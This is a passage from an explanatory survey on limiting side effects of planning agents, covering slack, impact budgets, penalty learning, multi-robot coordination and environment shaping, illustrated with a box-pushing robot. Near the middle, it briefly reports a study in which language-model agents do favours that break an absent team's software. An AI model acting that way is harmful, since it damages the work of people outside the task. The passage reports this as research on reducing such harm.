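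The researchers set η directly in these experiments, so the comparison doesn't test the version with the (1 − γ)δ guarantee. The problems had no discounting, so that version would have made η zero and left no slack. The results do show that a hand-picked local slack can work reasonably well, but it lacks the guarantee about total loss that is the reason for using slack.

The exact method can be slow because the full linear programme covers every state. Miura and colleagues therefore developed heuristic search methods that start from the initial state and add other states only when the best plan so far might reach them. One variant first solves the task alone, then reuses the resulting estimates for the later objectives. The table gives planning times for this variant, with a slack of 1 for each of the first two objectives.

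| Problem | States in the problem | States generated by search | Full linear programme (seconds) | Search (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race track "blank" | 74,636 | 3,429 | 812.6 | 26.0 |
| Race track "sym" | 61,862 | 3,803 | 142.3 | 47.7 |
| Race track "track1" | 14,270 | 7,818 | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| Hybrid car, Amherst to Northampton | 34,777 | 2,605 | 195.4 | 67.6 |

Search saves a lot of time when most states are irrelevant. It saved very little on "track1", where it had to generate more than half of the states. In the largest rescue problems, some with about 89 million states, the full linear programme solved no cases within the limits of one hour and 2 GB of memory, while the search methods solved between 17 and 28 of every 30. These timings compare only exact methods, so they don't show how much longer an exact solution takes than lexicographic value iteration.

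### Why there is always a solution

A slack problem has a solution whenever the task does. A policy that achieves V* loses no task value, so it stays within any slack, even zero. The local rule also always leaves the agent an action, because the best action for the task has zero loss in every state. A problem with an impact budget may have no solution, because a designer can set the limit below the lowest impact the agent can achieve.

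In a task that ends at a goal, an agent that minimises side effects might never finish, because standing still usually does no damage. Miura and colleagues prove that an optimal policy that is certain to reach the goal still exists under two assumptions. At least one policy must be certain to reach the goal from every state, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite expected penalty on the first objective. An undiscounted penalty for each step satisfies the second assumption, because it adds up without limit if the agent never arrives. No finite slack can allow an infinite loss, so the agent has to finish the task.

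The second assumption applies only to the first objective. This is useful for side effects because an agent may go through most states without doing harm, and so without any impact penalty.

The guarantee also requires the objectives to form a single chain. Wray's dissertation allows more complicated arrangements, in which several objectives, each with its own slack, limit the same later one. These earlier objectives can conflict: if the fastest route uses a lot of battery and the route that uses the least battery is very slow, there may be no policy within a small slack of the best on both objectives.

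Even when a solution exists, it may do a lot of damage. If the owner of the box allows only three extra steps, the only route left crosses the rug. The robot takes it and does 10 units of damage, and it would make the same choice if the damage were 1,000.

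## Experiments on side effects with task-first slack

Lexicographic value iteration requires the impact of every action to be specified before planning. A robot whose designers overlooked the rug lacks this information. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed their slack experiments for this situation, first in their 2020 paper and then in a longer 2022 study. Their agent starts with a model that is good enough to find the best policy for its task but contains no information about side effects. After deployment, the agent learns about side effects from feedback or by trying out actions, then replans within a slack.

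Both studies cover side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as a dirty rug or a splashed pedestrian. None of these side effects stops the agent from finishing its task. The researchers assume that harm appears immediately after the action that causes it, and that the same action in the same state always causes it.

This scope matters because the slack rule puts no limit on damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that safety-critical harm can justify taking a system out of service and correcting its reward function, but they want to spare designers that step when the harm is milder.

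### Adding a penalty to a finished model

The method has three steps:

1. The agent collects examples of actions and the penalties for them.
2. It trains a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the penalties for other actions.
3. It replans with the original task reward as the first objective and the learned penalty as the second, within the slack δ.

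The two reward functions stay separate so that new information about side effects can't corrupt the task reward. Designers of a self-driving car, for example, may have carefully tested that its model yields to pedestrians. If they rewrote the reward whenever someone reported a new side effect, they would have to repeat those tests.

Even with separate rewards, the replanned policy needs testing, because it is new and the slack limits only the total loss of task reward. If yielding to pedestrians is one part of that reward, the car could in principle yield less reliably in order to avoid a puddle.

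### Estimating the slack

An owner may not know how much slack the robot needs. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest slack with which the agent can finish the task and do no harm. For the box, it works like this:

1. Solve the task as usual. The best plan is the rug route, with a task value of 10.
2. Disable every action that causes harm, which here means every push over the rug or the mat.
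3. Solve the task again. The bare-floor route is the only delivery route left, with a task value of 4.
4. Take the difference, 10 − 4 = 6.

The bare-floor route is the best harmless way to deliver the box, so if the slack applies to the whole run, any value below 6 would exclude all harmless deliveries. But both papers define their planner with the local slack rule, and under that rule a slack of 6 was far too small at the fork in the previous section.

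The accuracy of the algorithm's estimate also depends on whether the agent has learned which actions are harmful. If the robot had learned about the rug but not the mat, the algorithm would disable only the rug and return 4. The robot would then take the mat route as if it were clean.

Now suppose furniture blocks the bare floor. Every remaining delivery route does some damage, so after step 2 there is no way to deliver the box, and the algorithm returns an infinite slack. Leaving the box doesn't count as a solution because the algorithm looks for a way to complete the task. An infinite result means that no amount of slack makes a harmless delivery possible, and the owner has to choose a finite slack instead. If the estimate is finite but higher than the owner will accept, they have to choose a lower one.

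### Spending the slack on small improvements

A finite estimate can also be a poor choice. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the agent will use the full slack to reduce side effects even if the improvement is minimal. In their example, a slack of half the best task value avoids all harm, while a slack of a quarter leaves an expected penalty of 3. The estimation algorithm returns the larger slack without comparing the 3 units of penalty removed with the extra quarter of task value given up. They note that in many problems the reduction would not be worth the loss.

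The same thing can happen with the box. Suppose the mat route left only a faint mark, with damage of 0.1 instead of 5. With a slack of 6, the robot would still take two extra steps to stay on the bare floor. With a weighted penalty of λ = 0.5, it would take the mat route, which scores 5.95 against 4 for the bare floor.

If several plans within the slack do equally little harm, the planner selects the one with the highest task value, so the robot takes extra steps only when they reduce harm. Even with a slack of 100, it would take the 16-step route.

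Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), go further and put no limit on the cost of a plan. Their planner minimises side effects among all plans that reach the goal. It would send the robot over the bare floor even if that took 1,600 steps. This removes the need to choose a slack, but it suits only tasks where speed and cost hardly matter.

One test problem has a robot truck that leaves oil on every cell it crosses on the way to a factory. Animals can't enter oily cells, and the truck can clean at most three of them. An ordinary plan made three of the animals' possible goals unreachable. A plan that minimised this harm blocked only one, though finding it took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

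### Six ways to learn about harm

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several sources of information about side effects. In the table, an action always means an action in a particular state.

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People rarely know exact penalties |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action among those the agent asks about | Mild and severe harm look the same |
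| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severely harmful actions | The agent never learns about mild harm |
| Corrections | A person watches a run, stops the agent before a harmful action and names a better one | Someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the task, and the agent treats every difference from its own policy as harm | The agent learns nothing about states the person didn't visit |
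| Exploration | The agent tries random actions and receives the penalties | Trying harmful actions may be unsafe outside a simulator |

Approval, corrections and demonstrations indicate only whether an action is acceptable, not how large its penalty is. The agent records a penalty of zero for an acceptable action and the highest penalty in the problem for an unacceptable one. Corrections and demonstrations introduce a further bias because the agent assumes that every action the person didn't choose is unacceptable, when some may be just as good, such as a different way round a rug.

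The researchers tested these sources in two simulated domains, each with five 15×15 grids, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. In the box-pushing domain, every action takes one unit of time, and each push over a harmful surface incurs a penalty of 10 or 5, as in the box example. In the driving domain, a move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed incurs a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise.

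The experiments compared the learning agents with an agent that never learns about side effects and an oracle agent that knows every penalty in advance.

### What the agents learned

When the agent could avoid all harm, corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because the agent kept causing mild harm. Demonstrations, even in larger numbers, didn't always help much, but they were better than no feedback.

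Exploration worked well too, although the agents saw only a small part of the grid. The researchers compared agents that chose a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed the best policy for the task. All three mostly stayed near their usual route, where they most needed to know about side effects.

The estimated slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. Avoiding harm therefore took much less extra effort in these problems than in the box example, where the bare-floor route takes 60% more steps than the rug route. The experiments show that the method works when a harmless route takes little extra effort, but they provide less evidence about cases where the owner faces a hard choice between doing the task well and avoiding harm.

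The researchers also created box-pushing problems in which every route caused some harm. The estimation algorithm gives no finite slack for these problems, so they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost. Strict approval did worse here because the agent penalizes the mild and severe surfaces equally and has no reason to prefer the mild one. Demonstrations did as well as the other sources. The 2020 paper reports similar results for driving, but the 2022 study explains that harm is always avoidable in the driving problems, since the car can always slow down.

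A fixed percentage may also be too small to help. In the box example with the bare floor blocked, 15% of the ten-step route allows only 1.5 extra steps. The mat route takes four extra steps, so the robot would cross the rug.

### Varying the slack

In another experiment, the researchers gave the agents between 40% and 100% of the estimated slack on problems where all harm was avoidable. They used 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 episodes of exploration. Side effects tended to decrease as the slack grew, while the cost of the task changed very little. With some types of feedback, extra slack made no difference, because the agents hadn't learned enough to use it.

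The box example shows why the response to more slack can be uneven. At 40% of the estimate, the slack is 2.4 and the robot still crosses the rug. It switches to the mat when the slack reaches 4, about 67% of the estimate, and to the bare floor only at 6, the full estimate, so raising the slack from 4 to 5 would bring no improvement.

### When the agent can't see the rug

All of these results depend on the agent's description of its surroundings. In the main box-pushing experiments, the agent learned penalties based on whether it was pushing the box and what surface it was on. Saisubramanian and colleagues then removed the surface type, which a designer could easily leave out because it has no effect on the task. Whatever type of feedback they received, the agents became worse at learning about and avoiding side effects.

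If the description leaves out the surface type, a push over a rug looks the same as a push over a bare floor. Only the push over the rug is penalized, so the feedback seems contradictory. If the robot learns an average penalty for every push, it can reduce the total only by pushing fewer times, which in the box example leads it back to the rug.

The same problem arose in the driving domain when the only feature was speed, because the car couldn't learn that speeding is harmful only near puddles. More slack doesn't solve this, since the agent can't tell which plans are worth a loss in task performance.

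Even with the right features, answering a large number of queries takes a lot of people's time, and few owners would answer 7,000 questions about where to push a box. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) presents a method meant to use that time better by choosing different types of feedback for different parts of the state space. In four simulated domains, the method reduced both avoidable and unavoidable side effects while using feedback efficiently.

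### The comparison with a weighted agent

Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested an agent with a weighted penalty adapted from relative reachability. The original method assumes knowledge that their agent doesn't have, so they calculated the deviation from penalties learned through random queries. They tried values of the weight β between 0.1 and 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training.

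This agent did poorly no matter how many queries it had. When the researchers gave it a perfect model of the penalties, it did much better and sometimes came close to the oracle. A weighted penalty can therefore find good plans in these problems. It also finds one in the box example, where a weight of 0.8 and a slack of 6 both lead the robot to the bare floor.

The slack rule has an advantage when penalties are uncertain. Suppose the robot underestimates the damage to the rug but is right about the mat and the bare floor. With a weight of 0.8, it goes back to crossing the rug if it estimates the rug damage at less than 7.5, because 10 − 0.8 × 7.5 = 4, the score of the bare-floor route. With a slack of 6, it stays on the bare floor as long as it thinks that route does the least damage. The slack rule requires the robot to rank the plans correctly by damage, and the weighted rule also requires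 it to get the scale of the damage right.

However, this may not explain the experiment. Random queries return exact penalties, so the learned model should approach the perfect one as the number of queries grows. The slack agent did well with 500 random queries, yet the weighted agent still did poorly with 7,000. Perhaps small remaining errors were enough to change the weighted agent's choices, or perhaps the step that turned penalties into deviations distorted them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

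The tuning was also uneven. An algorithm fitted the slack to each problem, while the reported weighted agent used a single weight. The researchers kept this weight, β, below 1 because the task had priority, but a weight below 1 doesn't guarantee that priority when the deviation and the task penalties are in different units. If the deviation uses the same scale as the penalties, a weight of 0.8 makes one push over the rug as bad as eight extra steps. If the deviation runs only from 0 to 1, the same weight makes the push less bad than a single step. Krakovna and colleagues had searched a much wider range of weights for their original method.

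 This comparison is therefore weak evidence against weighted penalties in general. It shows that one adapted version, with one weight, failed with learned penalties.

A recent experiment with language-model agents suggests that good information about harm can matter as much as the penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), software agents do one another favours that can break an absent team's work. A penalty for harmful favours made the agents safer, partly because they helped each other less. An automatic check that reported errors elsewhere in the software cut the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 25.5%, and to 20.7% when it identified the exact code responsible. The overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 82.5% with the basic check and to 87% with the more specific one.

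### Several robots sharing a building

Robots that are harmless individually can also have harmful side effects when they act together. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of robots pushing boxes in neighbouring rooms. One robot makes little noise, but two pushing at the same time make a lot. The robots can plan their deliveries independently but have to coordinate to keep the noise down.

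The slack-estimation algorithm doesn't carry over easily to settings with more than one robot. Harm that one robot can't avoid may be avoidable if another robot waits, so it is hard to say in advance which harm is unavoidable. Someone also has to decide how to divide the slack, for example which of two robots should wait.

Choudhury and colleagues gave each robot its own slack and tried different amounts. Each robot uses Q-learning for its own task and discards the actions that exceed its slack. Neighbouring robots then exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest joint penalty.

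With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the side effects, and the robots kept at least 90% of their original task value. Robots that divided each joint penalty equally without communicating removed about 50% and gave up more task value. In the largest test, with seven robots on bigger grids, coordination removed 90% of the side effects.

The robots used much less slack than they were allowed. The table gives the average percentage used in the box-pushing tests. Each independent robot had its own penalty function, which would be hard to obtain in practice.

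| Robots | Coordinated | No communication | Independent |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4.06 | 6.63 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 7.25 | 7.45 | 5.23 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 9.47 | 3.65 |
| 7 | 35.91 | 45.65 | 26.36 |

The independent robots generally used the least slack, but they also removed the least harm. Slack use was low throughout because the local rule is cautious. The warning about spending the whole slack applies to a planner that can use all of it, whereas these robots left most of theirs unused. A less cautious rule might have avoided some of the remaining harm.

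### Dividing the blame

Coordinating robots takes more computation as their number grows. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) instead divides the joint penalty so that each robot can replan alone. A central monitor observes the harm and calculates how much lower the penalty could have been if one robot had acted differently, such as by carrying a smaller shelf through a narrow corridor.

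Let R be the joint penalty, R_max the highest possible penalty, and R_i the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the blame for robot i is

b_i = ½ [R_max + (R − R_i)]

blame_i = R × b_i / (sum of b over all robots)

Suppose two robots block a corridor, and R and R_max are both 10. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 2, and the other only to 8. Their b values are 9 and 6, so they receive penalties of 6 and 4. A robot that couldn't have reduced the penalty at all would still get some blame, because its b value would be 5.

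Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse. With 100 robots, the basic version took about 4 minutes for underwater sampling, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen. They also ran two real robots on a map where some harm was inevitable. Robots that ignored side effects were in harmful states 40.33% of the time, compared with 10.33% for robots using a version of the method that also learned to predict penalties in new situations.

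The robots had to complete their tasks optimally, which amounts to a slack of zero. They could still reduce harm by choosing among equally short routes, which a grid often has. But some harm remained in the simulations even when every robot replanned, and the researchers attribute this to putting the task first. A positive slack might have removed more.

### Priorities that depend on the place

Always putting the task first may also be wrong. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the order of objectives depend on the context. For example, an underwater robot that collects chemical samples normally prioritizes delivery, but it prioritizes avoiding damage to coral when it carries a sample near a reef, and saving battery power when currents are strong.

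The planner finds a policy for each order as if that order applied everywhere, then combines the policies by using the one that fits each state's context. The combined policy can trap the robot. For example, the delivery policy might send it into a current while the battery policy sends it back out, so that it goes back and forth forever. The planner therefore checks for states from which the robot can never reach its goal. If it finds any, it recalculates the policies for the less important contexts and keeps the others fixed. This works whenever a policy without such traps exists.

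The researchers compared this method with a lexicographic MDP that handled the contexts one after another. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal, as a percentage.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexicographic MDP, one context after another | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Combined policies, traps not removed | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
| Combined policies, traps removed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
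| Traps removed, contexts learned from examples | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

In the last row, the agent had to infer the context of each state from ten expert runs. Its mistakes mattered most in the taxi domain, where results also varied widely. Results were similar in a trial with a real warehouse robot, which failed to reach its goal when the researchers left out the step that removes traps.

These orders allow no slack between the objectives. Near coral, the underwater robot would make a very long detour to prevent slight damage, much as a robot with a large slack would to avoid leaving a faint mark on a mat.

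## Impact budgets: capping side effects as a constraint

Slack limits the loss on the task but not the damage. An owner who won't accept more than 5 units of damage can instead set an impact budget of B = 5 and let the robot find the best delivery within it.

### The linear programme

An impact budget makes the planning problem a constrained MDP, a model that *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) traces to Altman's 1999 work.

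The planner can use the same kind of linear programme as for a global slack, with task value and impact changing places:

maximise Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ B

Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, r is the task reward and c is the impact. Both sums cover every state and action. The numbers x can't be negative, and they also have to fit the way the environment works. For every state s′,

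Σ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s, a)

where start(s′) is the probability that a run begins in s′ and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The left side counts how often the agent acts in s′, and the right side counts how often it starts or arrives there. Without these equations, the programme could give the robot credit for a thousand deliveries that it never made.

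The problem has one equation per state and only one budget, so if it has a solution, at least one best policy randomises in at most one state.

If γ is below 1, the programme discounts damage as well as reward. At γ = 0.95, a stain made 14 steps later counts about half as much, even though it does the same damage to the rug. A designer who wants to cap total impact should therefore leave it undiscounted, which is simple when every run ends after a limited number of steps.

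### Four kinds of cap

"At most 5 units of damage" can mean several things. The cap might limit the average damage over many deliveries, the damage in every delivery, how often a delivery exceeds 5 units, or the damage from each action. To illustrate the last, suppose the rug's damage comes from five pushes of 2 units each and the mat's from five pushes of 1 unit each.

| Cap | Best policy for the box | Average task value | Average damage | Worst damage |
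|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average damage of at most 5 | Rug half the time, bare floor half the time | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| At most 5 in every run | Mat | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| More than 5 in at most 10% of runs | Rug one time in ten, mat otherwise | 6.4 | 5.5 | 10 |
| At most 1 per action | Mat | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The cap on the average gives the fastest deliveries, with a mean of 13 steps compared with 14 for the mat. But half of these deliveries soil the rug badly, so an owner with only one box to move faces a 50% chance of that damage.

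A cap on average damage does limit how often severe harm can happen. With a cap of 5 units, at most half of the runs can do 10 or more units of damage, because otherwise the average would exceed 5. In general, under a cap of B, the probability of doing k or more units is at most B/k, so with a cap of 5, an accident of 1,000 units can happen in at most one run in 200.

A cap on probability has the opposite weakness. It limits how often the robot exceeds 5 units but not by how much, so the robot would still cross the rug one time in ten even if that did 1,000 units of damage. Such a cap makes more sense when all breaches are about equally bad, or when nobody can rule a breach out. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses one for an agent that doesn't know in advance how its environment works. Because guaranteeing perfect safety would be impractical, the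 agent maximises reward subject to a limit on the probability of becoming unsafe at any point in a fixed-length run.

A cap on each action is the easiest to enforce, since the planner only has to delete actions. But it doesn't limit the total, so a robot could cross a hundred mats without breaking it. To guarantee a total of at most 5 over a 14-step route, the designer would have to limit each action to 5/14, or about 0.36 units. That would rule out crossing the mat, even though its total of exactly 5 is within the limit. The local slack rule has the same problem with task losses.

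### Keeping track of what is left

A cap on every run requires the agent to remember how much damage it has already done. Suppose the owner allows 10 units of damage per delivery, and half the time the box scrapes a door frame on the way to the fork, using up 5 of them. The robot can cross the rug if it reaches the fork with all 10 units left, but has to take the mat if it has only 5. A policy that depends only on the robot's position has to allow for the scrape and choose the mat every time.

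The solution is to add the remaining budget, b, to the state. After each action, the planner subtracts the damage:

b′ = b − damage

It removes every action that could take b below zero, as well as every action that could lead to a state with no permitted actions. This leaves an ordinary MDP, so standard methods can solve it and the agent doesn't need to randomise. At the fork, the robot takes the rug if it has at least 10 units left, the mat if it has at least 5 but less than 10, and the bare floor otherwise.

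*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies learning with budgets of this kind. In one example, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and two actions. The safe action always uses 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. The risky action uses 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward of 0.8. Both use 0.5 on average, so a method that caps only average use chooses the risky action. But in the paper's setting, a run ends as soon as it exceeds the budget. The risky action then earns its reward only half the time, for an average of 0.4, so the safe action is better.

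Ending the run once the budget is exceeded comes too late to prevent side effects, because the action that exceeded the budget has already done the damage. It makes more sense when the budget is a battery charge or a game character's health. For side effects, the planner has to consider the worst outcome of an action before the robot takes it.

Tracking the budget makes the problem larger. If damage comes in whole units and the budget is 10, there are 11 possible amounts left, so the planner has 11 times as many states. With separate budgets of 10 for stains, scratches and noise, it has 1,331 times as many. Chen, Hu and colleagues report that the computation their method needs grows exponentially with the number of separate budgets, and they doubt that this can be avoided. The amount of experience the agent needs grows much more slowly. The damage an action does doesn't depend on how much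 budget is left, so what the agent learns at one budget level applies to all of them.

Damage that can take any value is harder to handle, because a tiny difference in the remaining budget can change the best plan. With 4.99 units left, for example, the robot can't use the mat. A designer can round all damage up to whole units, which still enforces the cap but may rule out plans that would have stayed within it.

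*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) presents a learning method that stays within a budget in every run, apart from cases of probability zero. The budget limits the number of actions or their total cost, such as fuel or wear on a machine. Such a budget reduces side effects only if the cost reflects them. Limiting the box robot's steps would increase them, since the rug route is the shortest.

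### When the count starts again

The designer also has to decide over what period the damage counts. Suppose the robot has ten boxes to deliver and the damage from each delivery adds up.

| Budget | Plan | Total task value | Total damage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5 for each delivery | Mat ten times | 60 | 50 |
| 50 for all ten deliveries | Rug five times, bare floor five times | 70 | 50 |

The shared budget gives the same average result as tossing a coin before each delivery, but the total cannot exceed 50. The budget still allows a severe stain on any one day.

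Chen, Hu and colleagues prefer a budget that resets with each run, because in many applications the resource resets too. For example, a player who restarts a game gets full health again. But stains stay until somebody removes them. With a budget of 5 units per delivery and one delivery a day, the robot may do up to 1,825 units of damage in a year.

A budget that resets also depends on what counts as one task. The owner might ask the robot to push the box to the middle of the rug, and later to push it the rest of the way. If each half does 5 units of damage, both tasks stay within the cap, although together they do as much damage as the forbidden route.

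A longer period avoids this problem but requires the robot to plan further ahead. If it plans each delivery separately, it will use the whole budget of 50 on the first five rug crossings. If somebody then puts furniture on the bare floor, the robot can't make any more deliveries. A robot that had kept 5 units in reserve could still use the mat once.

### A budget of zero

When the budget is zero, the kind of cap hardly matters. Impact is never negative, so the average can be zero only if the robot does no damage in any run. Anwar and colleagues therefore treat a zero budget as a ban on every action that has an impact, and a positive budget as a soft limit.

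They also study how an agent can learn such bans from demonstrations. In their example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. The agent's simulator doesn't show the lion, but the agent can infer from the detour that it should avoid the shorter bridge. In training, they set the budget slightly above zero because their learned cost function gives every action at least a small cost, so no policy could have met a budget of exactly zero.

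*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the environment as a set of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The agent may change free features and must not change locked ones. It doesn't know whether the remaining features are free or locked, so it treats them as locked until a person tells it they are free. In the linear programme, x(s, a) must be zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

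In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path dirties a carpet. Other paths open a door, and some of them also require moving one of two boxes. The building contains another box and another door, but no best plan would touch them, whatever changes the person allowed, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already knows one safe plan and may ask the person one question about at most k features. For each possible question, the robot works out its worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by asking that question instead of a different one. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Over 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in much less time.

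Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drop the assumption that a safe plan is known. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the person. It must also reach the goal at least a set fraction of the time, since it could otherwise satisfy every ban by standing still.

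The order in which the robot asks its questions matters. In one example, two routes lead to a switch. Both change feature 1, but one also changes feature 2 and the other also changes feature 3. The table gives the average number of questions the robot needs to ask.

| Probability that features 1, 2 and 3 are free | Ask about feature 1 first | Ask about feature 2 first |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.70 | 2.24 |
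| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.71 | 2.09 |

In the top row, asking about feature 1 is efficient because a "no" rules out both routes. In the bottom row, a safe route is unlikely, and the robot can usually prove none exists by asking about features 2 and 3.

Finding the exact best order took about 41 seconds per question in simulated rooms with 14 carpets. Two approximate methods needed nearly as few questions and were much faster.

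This approach suits a robot that is new to a building and has somebody to ask. The robot still needs a complete list of features that the person understands, and it can't protect a rug that isn't on the list. Permission is also all or nothing, so once the owner says the rug may get dirty, nothing limits how dirty it gets. Zhang and colleagues note that the linear programme could instead cap the time spent in unsafe states, which would turn the ban into a positive budget.

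The owner may not mind an open door as long as the robot closes it before finishing its task. Zhang and colleagues call such features revertible, and the robot can ask about them separately. The designer of any impact budget also has to decide whether temporary changes count.

### When no plan fits, and when too many do

Suppose furniture blocks the bare floor and the owner sets B = 4. If the cap applies to every run, the robot can cross neither the rug nor the mat, so it leaves the box where it is. If the cap applies to the average across runs, the robot crosses the mat on four runs in five and leaves the box in place on the other, for an average task value of 4.8.

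Neither result is a failure of the planner. Leaving the box does no damage, so there is always a policy within the budget. A budget could be impossible to meet if the truck leaked oil wherever it stood, if the impact measure counted changes the agent didn't cause, or if the designer also required the agent to complete the task. When no policy meets the budget, the software should report the conflict, since silently exceeding the budget would defeat its purpose.

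A generous budget, by contrast, gives the robot no reason to keep damage below the cap. Suppose the mat route took 15 steps, one fewer than the bare-floor route. With a cap of 5 on every run, the robot would do 5 units of damage to save that one step. The slack rule has the opposite problem, since it makes the robot take extra steps to avoid even the faintest mark.

If several plans are equally good for the task, the planner can solve a second linear programme to find the one with the least impact. This doesn't reduce task value, but it helps only when plans are exactly tied. To make the robot take an extra step to avoid 5 units of damage, the designer has to combine the budget with a small weighted penalty or a slack.

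### Harm that depends on the whole run

The harm from some side effects depends on a series of actions rather than on each action separately. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes through puddles, which its owner may tolerate occasionally but not throughout the journey. In the paper's version of the box problem, harm is mild if the robot dirties between 1% and 25% of the rug and severe if it dirties more.

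Their planner combines a slack with a set of caps:

maximise V(π)

subject to V* − V(π) ≤ δ, and frequency of category c ≤ α_c for each category of harm c

Every run falls into a single category, normally the most severe harm that occurs in it, so α for severe harm limits how often runs may cause severe harm. The researchers discount this frequency, which makes the caps slightly looser than their stated values. At γ = 0.99, a severe run that ends after 30 steps counts as 0.74 of a run. If every run had that length, a cap of 10% would allow severe harm in about 13.5% of them.

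The planner already maximises task value, so the slack here never changes which plan is best. Its only effect is to make the problem unsolvable if meeting the caps would reduce task value by more than the owner is prepared to lose.

To predict the category of a run, the agent learns a finite state controller, a small network of nodes that serves as its memory. After each action, the controller receives a few facts, such as whether the car was going fast or was in a puddle, and moves to another node. At the end of the run, it outputs a category. The planner adds the current node to the state, much as it would add the remaining budget, and can then solve the problem as a linear programme.

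With only 75 example runs for box pushing and 300 for driving, the controller classified about 90% of new runs correctly. The caps therefore apply to predicted harm, so the researchers checked the resulting policies in 10,000 simulated runs. They set all the caps to zero and compared their planner with a lexicographic planner that had perfect information about harm. The table shows the percentage of runs with a side effect, for harm that depends only on single actions.

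| Domain | Slack (% of task cost) | Lexicographic planner | Constrained planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Box pushing | 15 | 97.35 | No solution |
| Box pushing | 20 | 97.15 | 0 |
| Box pushing | 25 | 96.88 | 0 |
| Driving | 15 to 25 | 100 | 0.05 |

For harm that depends on the whole run, the constrained planner again found no solution to the box problem at 15% slack and avoided all harm at 20% and 25%. In the driving domain, it avoided all harm at every slack level.

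The lexicographic planner did so badly mainly because it used the local slack rule, which failed here as it did at the fork. In a smaller test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which lost 5 units, exactly the slack. The constrained planner wrapped the box, but the local rule, with γ at 0.99, allowed a loss of only 0.05 per choice. A planner that minimised harm within a global slack would also have wrapped the box, so the comparison is evidence against the local rule, not against putting the task first.

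The owner can learn from the missing solution at 15% that a harmless delivery costs between 15% and 20% more than usual. But the owner still needs a plan, and the constrained planner returned none. The slack rule would have returned the least harmful delivery within 15%.

### Changing the room instead of the route

If no plan meets the cap, the owner can also change the environment. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe how a person might do this for a robot that knows nothing about side effects:

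1. The robot plans its task as usual and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the harm. If it is within their tolerance, they stop.
3. Otherwise, they choose the change with the greatest benefit, which is the reduction in harm minus the cost of the change.
4. The robot plans again. If it can't complete the task within its slack, measured from the best task value in the original room, the person undoes the change and tries another.

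This procedure uses all three rules. It gives the robot a slack and the person a budget for harm, and it chooses between changes using a weighted sum, which requires harm and cost to be in the same units. If no worthwhile change brings the harm within the budget, the procedure returns the least harmful arrangement it has found, which still exceeds the budget.

The best changes don't alter the robot's route. If the owner of the box puts a protective sheet over the rug, the rug route has a task value of 10 and does no damage, so it beats every other plan under any weight, slack or budget.

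With no slack, the person in a simulated box-pushing problem with 24 possible changes needed to see at most five runs to find a change that prevented all harm. In a driving problem with between 10 and 300 cars, changes such as filling potholes reduced harm substantially as the number of cars grew. One repair helps every car, while correcting each car's behaviour would require somebody to watch them all.

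The researchers also asked people whether they would make such changes, and analysed 180 responses for each of two scenarios. About 74% would put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% would install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. Of those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. These are survey answers, so they may overstate what people would actually do.

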